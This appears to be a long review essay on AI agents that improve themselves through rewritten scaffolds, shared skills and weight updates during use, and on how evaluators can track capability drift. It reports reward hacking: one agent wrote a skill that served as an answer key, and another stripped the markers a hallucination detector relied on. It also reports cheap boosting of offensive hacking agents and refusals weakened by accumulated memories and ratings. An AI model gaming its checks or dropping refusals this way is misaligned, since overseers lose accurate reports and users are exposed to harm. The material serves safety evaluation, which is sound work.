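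*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that learned only from their failures. They learned to solve some of the tasks they had failed, but they improved little on unseen tasks, and some got worse as they accumulated experience. A developer who measured improvement by rerunning old failures would overestimate it.

Other results are more encouraging. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), an agent revised its skills on three groups of questions that require looking up data with tools. Its accuracy then rose by 3.8 points on those groups and by 4.5 points on three groups it had not yet learned from. The skills recorded small, local fixes for mistakes that recur across groups, which may be why they also helped on the new ones. In *EvolvingBrain* (2026), when agents moved to unfamiliar kinds of simulated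 scientific investigation, their success rate fell by 12.4 points with a self-built skill library and by 14.4 points without one. This is weaker evidence because the difference is small for a test of 30 tasks.

### How an agent rewrites its own software

The best-known agent that rewrites its own scaffold is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and then repeated five steps:

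1. Choose a parent. A program picks an agent from an archive of all earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. Diagnose failures. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a feature that would have helped.
3. Edit the code. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
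4. Test. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it looks promising.
5. Archive. The program keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weak agents in the archive can be useful because a feature that doesn't help at first may help several generations later. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the results were worse. A company that used this loop in a product would still need to choose which version from the archive to give its customers.

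After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent had given itself better editing tools, a way to manage long contexts and a step for reviewing its own work. A version in which the original agent made all the edits did worse, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving themselves. The SWE-bench figures are estimates from part of the benchmark, because running all of it for every agent would have cost too much.

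In the earlier systems, an agent based each edit on a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) added two kinds of comparison to the diagnosis step. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's attempt at the same task.

Comparing failed tasks could help an agent find a fault in its scaffold. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. An agent that sees only this task fail has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the faulty part at random. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only four of those parts, the chance rises to 1 in 4. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, which also assumes that the comparison does point to the fault.

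The experiments tested the idea with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The table compares this approach with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that uses one failure at a time and chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

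The paper's headline increase from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot compares scores on two different sets of tasks. The starting score comes from the 60-task subset, and the final score comes from all 225 tasks. The final score is still good evidence, because the agent developed on the subset alone and can't have scored that high just by tailoring itself to those tasks. Even if it solved all 60, it must have solved at least 150 of the other 165, or 91%.

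The SWE-bench improvement is much smaller, at six tasks out of 60. Small differences between the systems also mean little, because Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs. For example, when they removed the comparison between agents, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley system, which makes neither kind of comparison.

Both sets of experiments began with basic agents, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose a simple one so that improvements would be easy to see. Commercial coding assistants probably have less to gain, because engineers have already spent a long time improving their scaffolds. Evaluators who use a simple scaffold can also greatly underestimate what a model could do with better software around it. Qwen's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with no change to its weights.

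### Gains that can be copied

When an agent's weights stay fixed, everything it has learned is in files, and anyone with the files can give them to another agent. Liu and colleagues froze the scaffold that had developed with Qwen on SWE-bench and ran it with two DeepSeek models that had not been used to develop it.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Mendel scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |
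| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The DeepSeek models gained more than the model that did the learning, possibly in part because the starting scaffold suited them badly. V4-Pro began with the lowest score of the three. The scaffold from the Polyglot experiment also transferred, and V4-Pro solved 96.9% of all 225 tasks with it. Liu and colleagues don't give V4-Pro's score with the starting scaffold on that benchmark, so it isn't clear how much the new scaffold contributed.

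Improvements can also carry over to different work. The Polyglot scaffold raised Qwen's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects. It also raised the score from 41.7% to 55.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley scaffold transferred less well and lowered the SWE-bench Pro score to 13.3%.

This kind of transfer makes capability drift harder to track. Suppose one customer's CodeBot spends a month working out a better way to find exploitable flaws and saves it as a skill. Another customer can install the skill in a minute. The second CodeBot's abilities then jump, though an evaluator could not have predicted this from its own history. People already share skills on a large scale. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills for SkillsBench, including duplicates across sources, compared with about 37,000 in a snapshot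 from January 2026. Most consist of a single text file.

The effect of a copied skill file varies with the model and scaffold that use it. The expert skills in SkillsBench added 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 and 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the same scaffold. With those skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of attempts in Claude Code and 53.1% in another scaffold, OpenHands. Testing a skill on the system that produced it therefore can't show what it will do elsewhere. Copying a file also copies its mistakes, and Liu and colleagues warn that a bad or malicious edit can persist in every version descended from it.

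### Keeping a change only after a hidden test

An agent that tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best will keep some that scored well only by luck. The risk is greatest when the agent has few results to compare. The Mendel experiments spread 200 task attempts over about 25 agents, or roughly eight each. One remedy is an update gate that uses hidden tasks. The agent learns from one set of tasks, and the developer keeps a change only if it also helps on a second set that the agent did not use to write it.

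Piao and colleagues built a gate of this kind into their own method, Generalizable Skill Optimization. The old and new versions attempt the same validation tasks. If R is the number of tasks that only the new version solves, and B is the number that only the old version solves, the method keeps the change when

R − 2B > 0

The researchers weighted breaking a task twice as heavily as repairing one because users lose more when a working feature breaks than when it fails to improve. They held out a third set of tasks until every method had chosen its final skill, so the gate could not distort the reported scores.

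Suppose a useless change alters the results of six validation tasks by chance, with each equally likely to get better or worse. A gate that accepts any net improvement would keep the change 34% of the time. The stricter gate, which needs at least five of the six to improve, would keep it 11% of the time. Over 20 rounds of useless changes, the stricter gate would still let at least one through with a probability of about 90%. A validation set also becomes less informative each time the developer reuses it, because the changes that survive are increasingly those that happen to suit its particular tasks.

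Generalizable Skill Optimization came first on every benchmark, beating the next-best method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. The gate can't explain all of this lead, because the method also keeps only a general guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for every task. It also lets the agent check its work and try again once, which the other methods did not allow.

Reading a proposed change takes less work than testing it but is much less reliable. Piao and colleagues asked a language model to judge skills from their text alone. It ranked pairs of finished skills in the same order as the test results 86% of the time, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. In one run, it judged two edits harmful, but one of them raised the score on new tasks by 10 points. The other lowered it by 5.

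Gates also fail if the agent can get at the test. In SkillsBench, the clearest success for self-written skills came on a task about fixing a web page, but the agent had written its skill in the environment where the grading took place. The skill listed the faulty components and every label the grader would check, so it worked as an answer key. Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has described a more direct case. The researchers wanted to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used, and one version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers their detector relied on.

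Later projects prevent the agent from reading or altering the test used to score it. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no access to the private tests or the results. In SkillEvolver, software blocks the agent from opening any file outside its own workspace. Skill∞ lets the agent rewrite everything in its procedure for improving skills except the part that calculates scores. Even with these measures, an agent can still get better at the test without getting better at the job if the test is a poor measure of the job.

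A small company could afford to run SkillEvolver or Mendel. SkillEvolver cost about $4 per task with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mendel's Polyglot run took 40 hours on eight data-centre graphics chips.

All of these results come from research runs. The Mendel agents worked in isolated containers with no network access, and Liu and colleagues say that any use outside such a setting would need a new safety review. The experiments also relied on tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Most requests to a deployed assistant can't be checked this way, so a CodeBot that rewrote itself during use would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the programmer accepted its suggestion.

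## Experiments on changing weights during use

If CodeBot changes its weights while it works, deleting its notes and skills no longer restores the version that evaluators tested, so it matters how long the new weights last. CodeBot might train on one hard problem and discard the change once it has an answer. It might keep every change for all later work. Or its developer might collect records of use, train on them in batches and release new weights every few hours or weeks, as Cursor does with Composer.

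*Continual Learning Exam* counts this kind of training as continual learning only when the weight changes carry over into later work. Discarded changes are still useful to evaluators because they show how well a model can do on a single problem with extra training. Interest is growing quickly, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment.

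### Training on one puzzle

*Test-time training* means changing a model's weights in response to the inputs it meets in use. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made the method well known in 2024 with ARC puzzles, in which a few solved examples show how to turn one coloured grid into another. Their system took five steps for each puzzle:

1. Hide the answer to one of the solved examples and treat it as a practice question. Each example yields one such question.
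2. Rotate, mirror and recolour the grids to make many more.
3. Train a small set of added weights, known as an adapter, on this practice material.
4. Solve several transformed copies of the real puzzle and take a vote.
5. Discard the adapter before the next puzzle.

With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. In some comparisons, training on each puzzle multiplied accuracy by up to six. Much stronger models have since beaten those scores, but the method is still used. It requires each puzzle to contain examples with known answers, and few requests to a coding assistant include them. A bug report with a failing test is probably the closest equivalent CodeBot would receive.

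### Training on open research problems

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on problems whose best answer nobody knew. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a program that can score any attempt. In each round, the model writes 512 attempts in eight groups, and each group starts from one promising earlier solution. The program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the best ones. After 50 rounds, which cost about $500, the researchers keep the best solution found.

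Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, raises the average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent attempt, so it maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2. With β = 2, the best attempt gets 71% of the total weight. If the weights were simply proportional to the scores, it would get 40%.

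| Problem | Previous best | Untrained model, best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA program on an MI300X chip, microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

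TTT-Discover set records on the first and third problems but not on the other two. On the Erdős problem, sampling from the untrained model achieved more than a third of the improvement over the old record. The result on TriMul, a calculation used in predicting protein structures, is a better candidate for a new capability. The untrained model's best program took almost four times as long as the best human program, while the trained model's best was faster than the human one.

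This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the untrained model started every attempt from scratch while TTT-Discover built on earlier solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept TTT-Discover's search and replaced the training with a memory store. The model wrote down guidelines for producing code that runs and strategies that had raised a score, and its weights stayed fixed. With gpt-oss-120b, the results were:

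| Problem | Search alone | Search and training | Search and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

Memory beat training in all nine combinations of problem, model and search method, and used 83–85% less computation in the analysis that compared the two. In two of the nine, even search alone slightly beat training. The training scores come from the original papers rather than new runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. But the model evidently did not need new weights to reach these solutions. On these maths problems, training helped the model make better use of abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues did not test TriMul, so it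 is still unknown whether the model needed new weights there.

Some of the best results of 2026 come from training only a small part of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small model, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, with a large frozen model, GLM-5.2. The small model suggests changes and GLM-5.2 carries them out, but only the small model learns from the scores. On a problem that involves packing irregular shapes, the pair scored 91.89, compared with 89.10 for the best human solution and 83.80 for an earlier search system that used GLM-5.2 without training.

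Most of the lead over TTT-Discover comes from the stronger frozen model. When Jiang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model instead, the system scored 83.19, about the same as the 83.72 from training gpt-oss-120b directly, and cost 58% less. The untrained systems also had different search budgets, and one of them ran for 500 iterations while the trained pair made 3,840 attempts. The design matters to evaluators because a cheap model trained alongside a large one can redirect it without changing the large model's weights.

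Training on rewards can also narrow the search too soon. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus for reasoning steps that a second network predicted poorly. The model then wrote more varied programs than under TTT-Discover, and average results improved on five of six maths problems, by up to 18.3%.

All these projects used problems chosen in advance. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) points out that a deployed assistant receives a mixture of requests and would first have to decide whether each one justifies training.

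### Rewarding the most common answer

Most requests come without a program that can score the answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the model for agreeing with itself. The system samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. It trains the model on 32 of the samples, then repeats the process with the updated model. The experiments ran on eight A100 chips. The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems before and after training on the same questions without their answers.

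| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 90.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

The gains also carried over to maths tests the model had not practised on. In one experiment, single answers from the trained model were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so copying that vote could not explain the whole improvement.

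Even so, most of this improvement looks like better use of existing ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. A model held back mainly by its mathematics would have done much better on the easy ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 3,072, and shrank to 624 after training. It had probably been rambling, or failing to state its answer in the required form. In a separate 2025 study, *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards, which can't have taught it any mathematics. The gain from majority voting was also only 17 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45 on the easiest.

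Zuo and colleagues explain that training works even when the vote is often wrong because most of the rewards are still correct. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that 5 of the 64 answers are correct, 10 share one wrong answer and 49 are wrong in other ways. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so only those 10 answers are rewarded. The other 49 wrong answers rightly get no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct. But training on this question still pushes the model towards its mistake. The overall improvement must come from other questions, or from general habits such as finishing the answer.

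If this continues, the correct answer can disappear from the samples, and training can no longer reward it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to detect this by tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. But these measures can look the same whether the model is settling on a wrong answer or the correct one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a systematic error in the majority answer generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Their method instead reduces the effect of chance in which answers the system samples, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is unstable. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

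A CodeBot rewarded for matching its own most common answer would therefore become more consistent, and usually more accurate on familiar work. If it already makes a security mistake most of the time, it could also come to make that mistake more often.

### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, is designed to absorb new information. It has an inner loop that updates the model and an outer loop that improves the updates:

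1. The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text.
2. A training program updates an adapter on that material.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop trains the model to write more material like the versions that led to the best answers.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on material the model wrote raised accuracy to 39.7% before the outer loop had run and to 47.0% after two rounds of it. Material from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. SEAL also let a 1-billion-parameter model choose its own practice data and training settings for a few simple ARC puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%.

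The model gained information that it could not previously recall, rather than just making better use of what it already knew. But an assistant with the passage in its memory store could read it again instead. The outer loop also requires questions with known answers, and each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds. When the researchers applied one update after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

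### Forgetting, collapse and four remedies

In earlier work on editing single facts, Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that thousands of successive edits to a model's weights caused gradual forgetting and then a sudden collapse that left the model useless.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of learning on one model, Qwen3-8B, which studied tool use, then finance questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. The usual measure of forgetting in such a sequence is *backward transfer*:

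backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final score − score just after learning the task)

If the model scored 70% on tool use after its first stage and 55% after its last, that task contributes −15 points.

Training was sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning at ten times the chosen rate made the model collapse in roughly one stage of about 16 steps. On tasks with very short answers, a rate that was safe on other tasks made models give the same answer to every input. A deployed system that retrains itself on whatever users send would have no one to adjust the rate for each new kind of task.

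One remedy is *self-distillation*, which trains the model on new material while also pulling its outputs towards those of its earlier version. Of the eight methods, only self-distillation ended the sequence at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. In a second experiment, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, it did not lower the score on unchanged facts once the researchers filtered out changes that were only reformatting and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Before those corrections, the score had appeared to halve, from about 0.30 to 0.15. But self-distillation also failed to learn the changed facts. A method can avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything, so tests of forgetting should also measure learning.

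*Sparse updates* limit each change to a few weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter and 89% when they trained every weight. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

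The other two remedies are *replay*, which mixes old kinds of material into the new training data, and *merging*, which moves the trained weights partway back to their old values. Both were central to the largest of these studies.

### Measuring change from the starting model

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, for legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project. The resulting model, Thomson, learned from documents and prepared examples rather than from customers' use, so it isn't a learning deployment. But its developers faced the same problem as anyone who keeps updating a finished model, and they tracked it unusually closely.

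Their tool was CapTrack, which Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built from 28 existing benchmarks. It covers what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions, and reports each result relative to the starting model:

relative change = (new score − starting score) / starting score

A fall of 1–5% counts as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major and anything larger as catastrophic. Testing a broad range of abilities matters because a model can get worse at some of them while its headline scores stay stable. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score on a standard knowledge test rose by 0.4%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

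Chen and colleagues ran a reduced version of CapTrack throughout training, using only 10–15% of each benchmark's examples to make repeated runs practical. They used largely different tests for the final results, which makes it less likely that those results reflect tuning to the tests used for monitoring. The table shows some of the final results, with the relative change calculated from the published scores.

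| Test | Starting model | Thomson | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8 | 28.5 | +14.9% |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 89.4 | 93.5 | +4.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software bugs) | 33.8 | 33.2 | −1.8% |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 93.3 | 90.0 | −3.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 54.0 | 48.3 | −10.6% |

The paper says its method almost completely eliminates forgetting. Most of the results fit that claim, but the drop on Terminal-Bench would count as major on CapTrack's scale. That drop is about five tasks out of 89, so chance may explain part of it. The AIME difference is one problem out of 30.

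Measuring only the starting and finished models would also have missed a large temporary drop in safety scores. The starting model scored 95.9 on adversarial safety tests, an intermediate version that the team had trained to change the model's values scored 78.8, and the finished model scored 93.4. A company that released every checkpoint would have released the lower-scoring intermediate version.

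About a third of the material in the first large training stage was replay. In trials with smaller models, better-chosen replay data raised coding scores by 5.4 points on average. Merging then combined the weights from before and after that stage:

θ(merged) = (1 − α) × θ(before) + α × θ(after)

A small α keeps most of the old model. Surprisingly, hard training followed by a cautious merge beat gentle training. Lower learning rates, shorter runs and adapters all protected general ability, but they weakened the new learning so much that, after the later stages, the model was no better than one that had skipped this stage. A developer can merge models this way before release, but it's less clear how a system that updates itself every few hours would choose α, since Chen and colleagues found good values by training and testing many versions.

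### Models built to keep updating

These remedies all apply to models whose designers expected training to end. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research proposed in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their test architecture, Hope, some blocks of weights update after short stretches of text to adapt to the current document, and others update much less often to preserve older knowledge. Hope did better than standard designs of similar size on language modelling and on finding information in long texts. However, the models had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and the experiments did not cover months of changing use.

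In-place test-time training is a related method that quickly updates some of an existing model's weights as the model reads. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* included it among the eight methods, resetting those weights after every input. The method learned little from the three-task sequence and did not absorb changed facts. This is to be expected from a system that resets, but the experiment did not test what would happen if the updates persisted.

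### When new weights beat stored text

Training takes more compute than writing a note and is harder to undo, so the case for training depends on what written notes can't do. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most situations, though the evidence for this is uneven.

The two text methods were ACE and GEPA. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request). It quickly improved by almost 40% on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, but anyone who had saved the finance prompt could have reloaded it. None of the eight methods kept its raw records and searched them, which worked best in the memory experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The paper therefore compares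 new weights only with a single block of instructions, and leaves open how they would compare with a good memory store.

Text-based learning did better on changed facts than the paper's conclusion suggests. GEPA had the highest score on them in the original version of the Wikipedia test, at 0.24, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. In the cleaned-up version, the best trained models scored about 0.22 on changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Each test set had 50 questions, so that gain amounts to two or three more correct answers.

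The case for changing weights is stronger when the lesson is a faint pattern spread over many examples, which is hard to put into a sentence. In one test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GEPA filled its prompt with generic advice about financial analysis, and both text methods did worse on future years. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future filings, but only the 50 filings from 2020 remained to predict by then, and guessing would do that well about 6% of the time. Another method, Cartridges, kept the model's weights frozen and trained a compressed memory for it to read. Its accuracy stayed at 55–58% on both past and future years, so changing the model itself may not be necessary even for this kind of lesson.

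Training made the clearest difference for a model that was too weak to do the work at all. The researchers gave agents chains of dependent actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model never completed a chain of three or more steps. After training on successful records, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains just by keeping an ACE playbook. The smaller model's gain is among the best evidence here of a new capability, but the records it trained on came from a stronger agent, not from its own experience.

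## Experiments that tracked hazardous abilities and refusals during learning

Most experiments on learning agents measure useful work, such as bugs fixed or exam questions answered. But an evaluator deciding whether CodeBot is still safe needs to know how its hazardous abilities change as it learns, and whether it still refuses the requests it refused at release. Few researchers have measured either. Almost all the work on hazardous abilities is in cybersecurity, and most of the work on refusals is on agents that learn through stored text.

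### Improving a hacking agent for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker with little money could improve a freely available agent. The agent ran on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and played capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden string. The attacker had eight hours on one H100 graphics chip, which cost under $36, and could not use a stronger model or outside information.

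The researchers tried five ways of improving the agent:

- Let it attempt each puzzle several times from scratch.
- Let it take more steps in each attempt.
- Have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure.
- Train the model on its own successful attempts at practice puzzles.
- Have the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools.

Only training and workflow redesign change the agent in ways that carry over to new targets, as a learning deployment would. A rewritten prompt helps with one puzzle, and extra attempts or steps cause no lasting change.

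The original agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 test puzzles in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method, prompt rewriting, raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. Some of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the 81% counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. But prompt rewriting also beat the same number of plain retries, so the agent did learn something from its failures.

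The gain amounts to about eight more of the 36 puzzles solved. Extra attempts can only add to the number of solved puzzles, so chance can't explain the direction of the gain, but its size is very uncertain. If the gain was exactly eight puzzles, a 95% confidence interval for similar puzzles runs from about 12 to 38 percentage points. Each puzzle is worth 2.8 points, so a difference of one or two puzzles is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The puzzles also come from a contest for high-school students, so they are a poor guide to attacks on well-defended networks.

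The model trained on only 33 successful attempts. After five passes through them, it did better on the test puzzles no matter how many tries it got. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, and it then did better on the first try at the practice puzzles but worse when it had many tries.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends on the target. Someone with a copy of a program can reset it and retry indefinitely, while a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found larger gains where the agent could start over. They recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

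### Retries compared with real gains

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using four newer open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent revised its own scaffold after failing at a target and had up to 16 attempts in all. An unchanged copy also got 16 attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the four models.

| Tasks | Unchanged, one attempt | Unchanged, 16 attempts | Revised after failures, up to 16 attempts |
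|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 19.3 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Simulated break-ins | 32.4 | 44.7 | 65.9 |
| Real software flaws, not described to the agent | 14.9 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| The same flaws, described to the agent | 18.9 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

Revising the scaffold beat plain retries in all 16 combinations of model and task set, by 13.6 points on average. This is better evidence of new ability than the 40% figure, because both methods had the same number of attempts. A single-attempt baseline can exaggerate the gain from revision. In the last row, the score rises from 18.9% to 37.5%, but retries alone account for 11.7 of the 18.6 points.

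These agents adapted to one target at a time, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether a revised agent did better on the next target. They did test ACE, the method that keeps a playbook of lessons, across many targets. With four attempts each, the agent with the playbook did worse than the unchanged agent in nine of the 16 combinations and better in six, and on average it lost about two points. A general lesson may not help with the next target because hacking tasks differ so much. On this evidence, an agent can get much better at breaking into a system it keeps working on without getting better at hacking in general.

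None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and there seems to be no published equivalent for biology. One likely reason is that a program can check immediately whether a break-in worked, while a laboratory procedure may take weeks to succeed or fail. Even in cybersecurity, the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists controlled, measurable learning across tasks as future work.

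### Refusals after harmless work

In the best-known study of refusals, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful behaviour that results from an agent's own learning. In their main memory experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes.

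| | Refused | Produced the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |

The model's weights were the same in both tests, and no attacker had tampered with the notes. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with notes neither refused nor produced the requested output.

That is a large effect, but it comes from one model at two points in time. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed seven models that learned only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then tested them on harmful tasks from three safety benchmarks. In all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the models carried out more of the harmful tasks after learning. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 14 points, much less than the change in refusals that Shao and colleagues found.

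Longer prompts might be to blame, because retrieved memories add length and models sometimes lose track of their instructions in long texts. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memories with the same length of extra detail in the system instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With memories | With padding instead |
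|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made almost no difference, so the effect must come from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless.

In a version where the agents kept learning as they worked, the researchers tested them every 20 steps. Harmful behaviour rose early and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs of over 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

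### Why harmless experience can weaken refusals

Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to what they call execution bias. A memory of a completed task records how to do something but not when to avoid doing it. For example, the steps for lighting a flame are useful for cooking, but an agent may follow the same steps when a request would start a fire. The researchers read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent either applied steps that were dangerous in the new setting or followed a general pattern for getting tasks done.

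Rewards can also cause drift. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored each interaction with the rating it received, and tested it every ten rounds. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and inferred that refunds please customers. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Monthly tests could easily miss such a change until long after it had affected customers.

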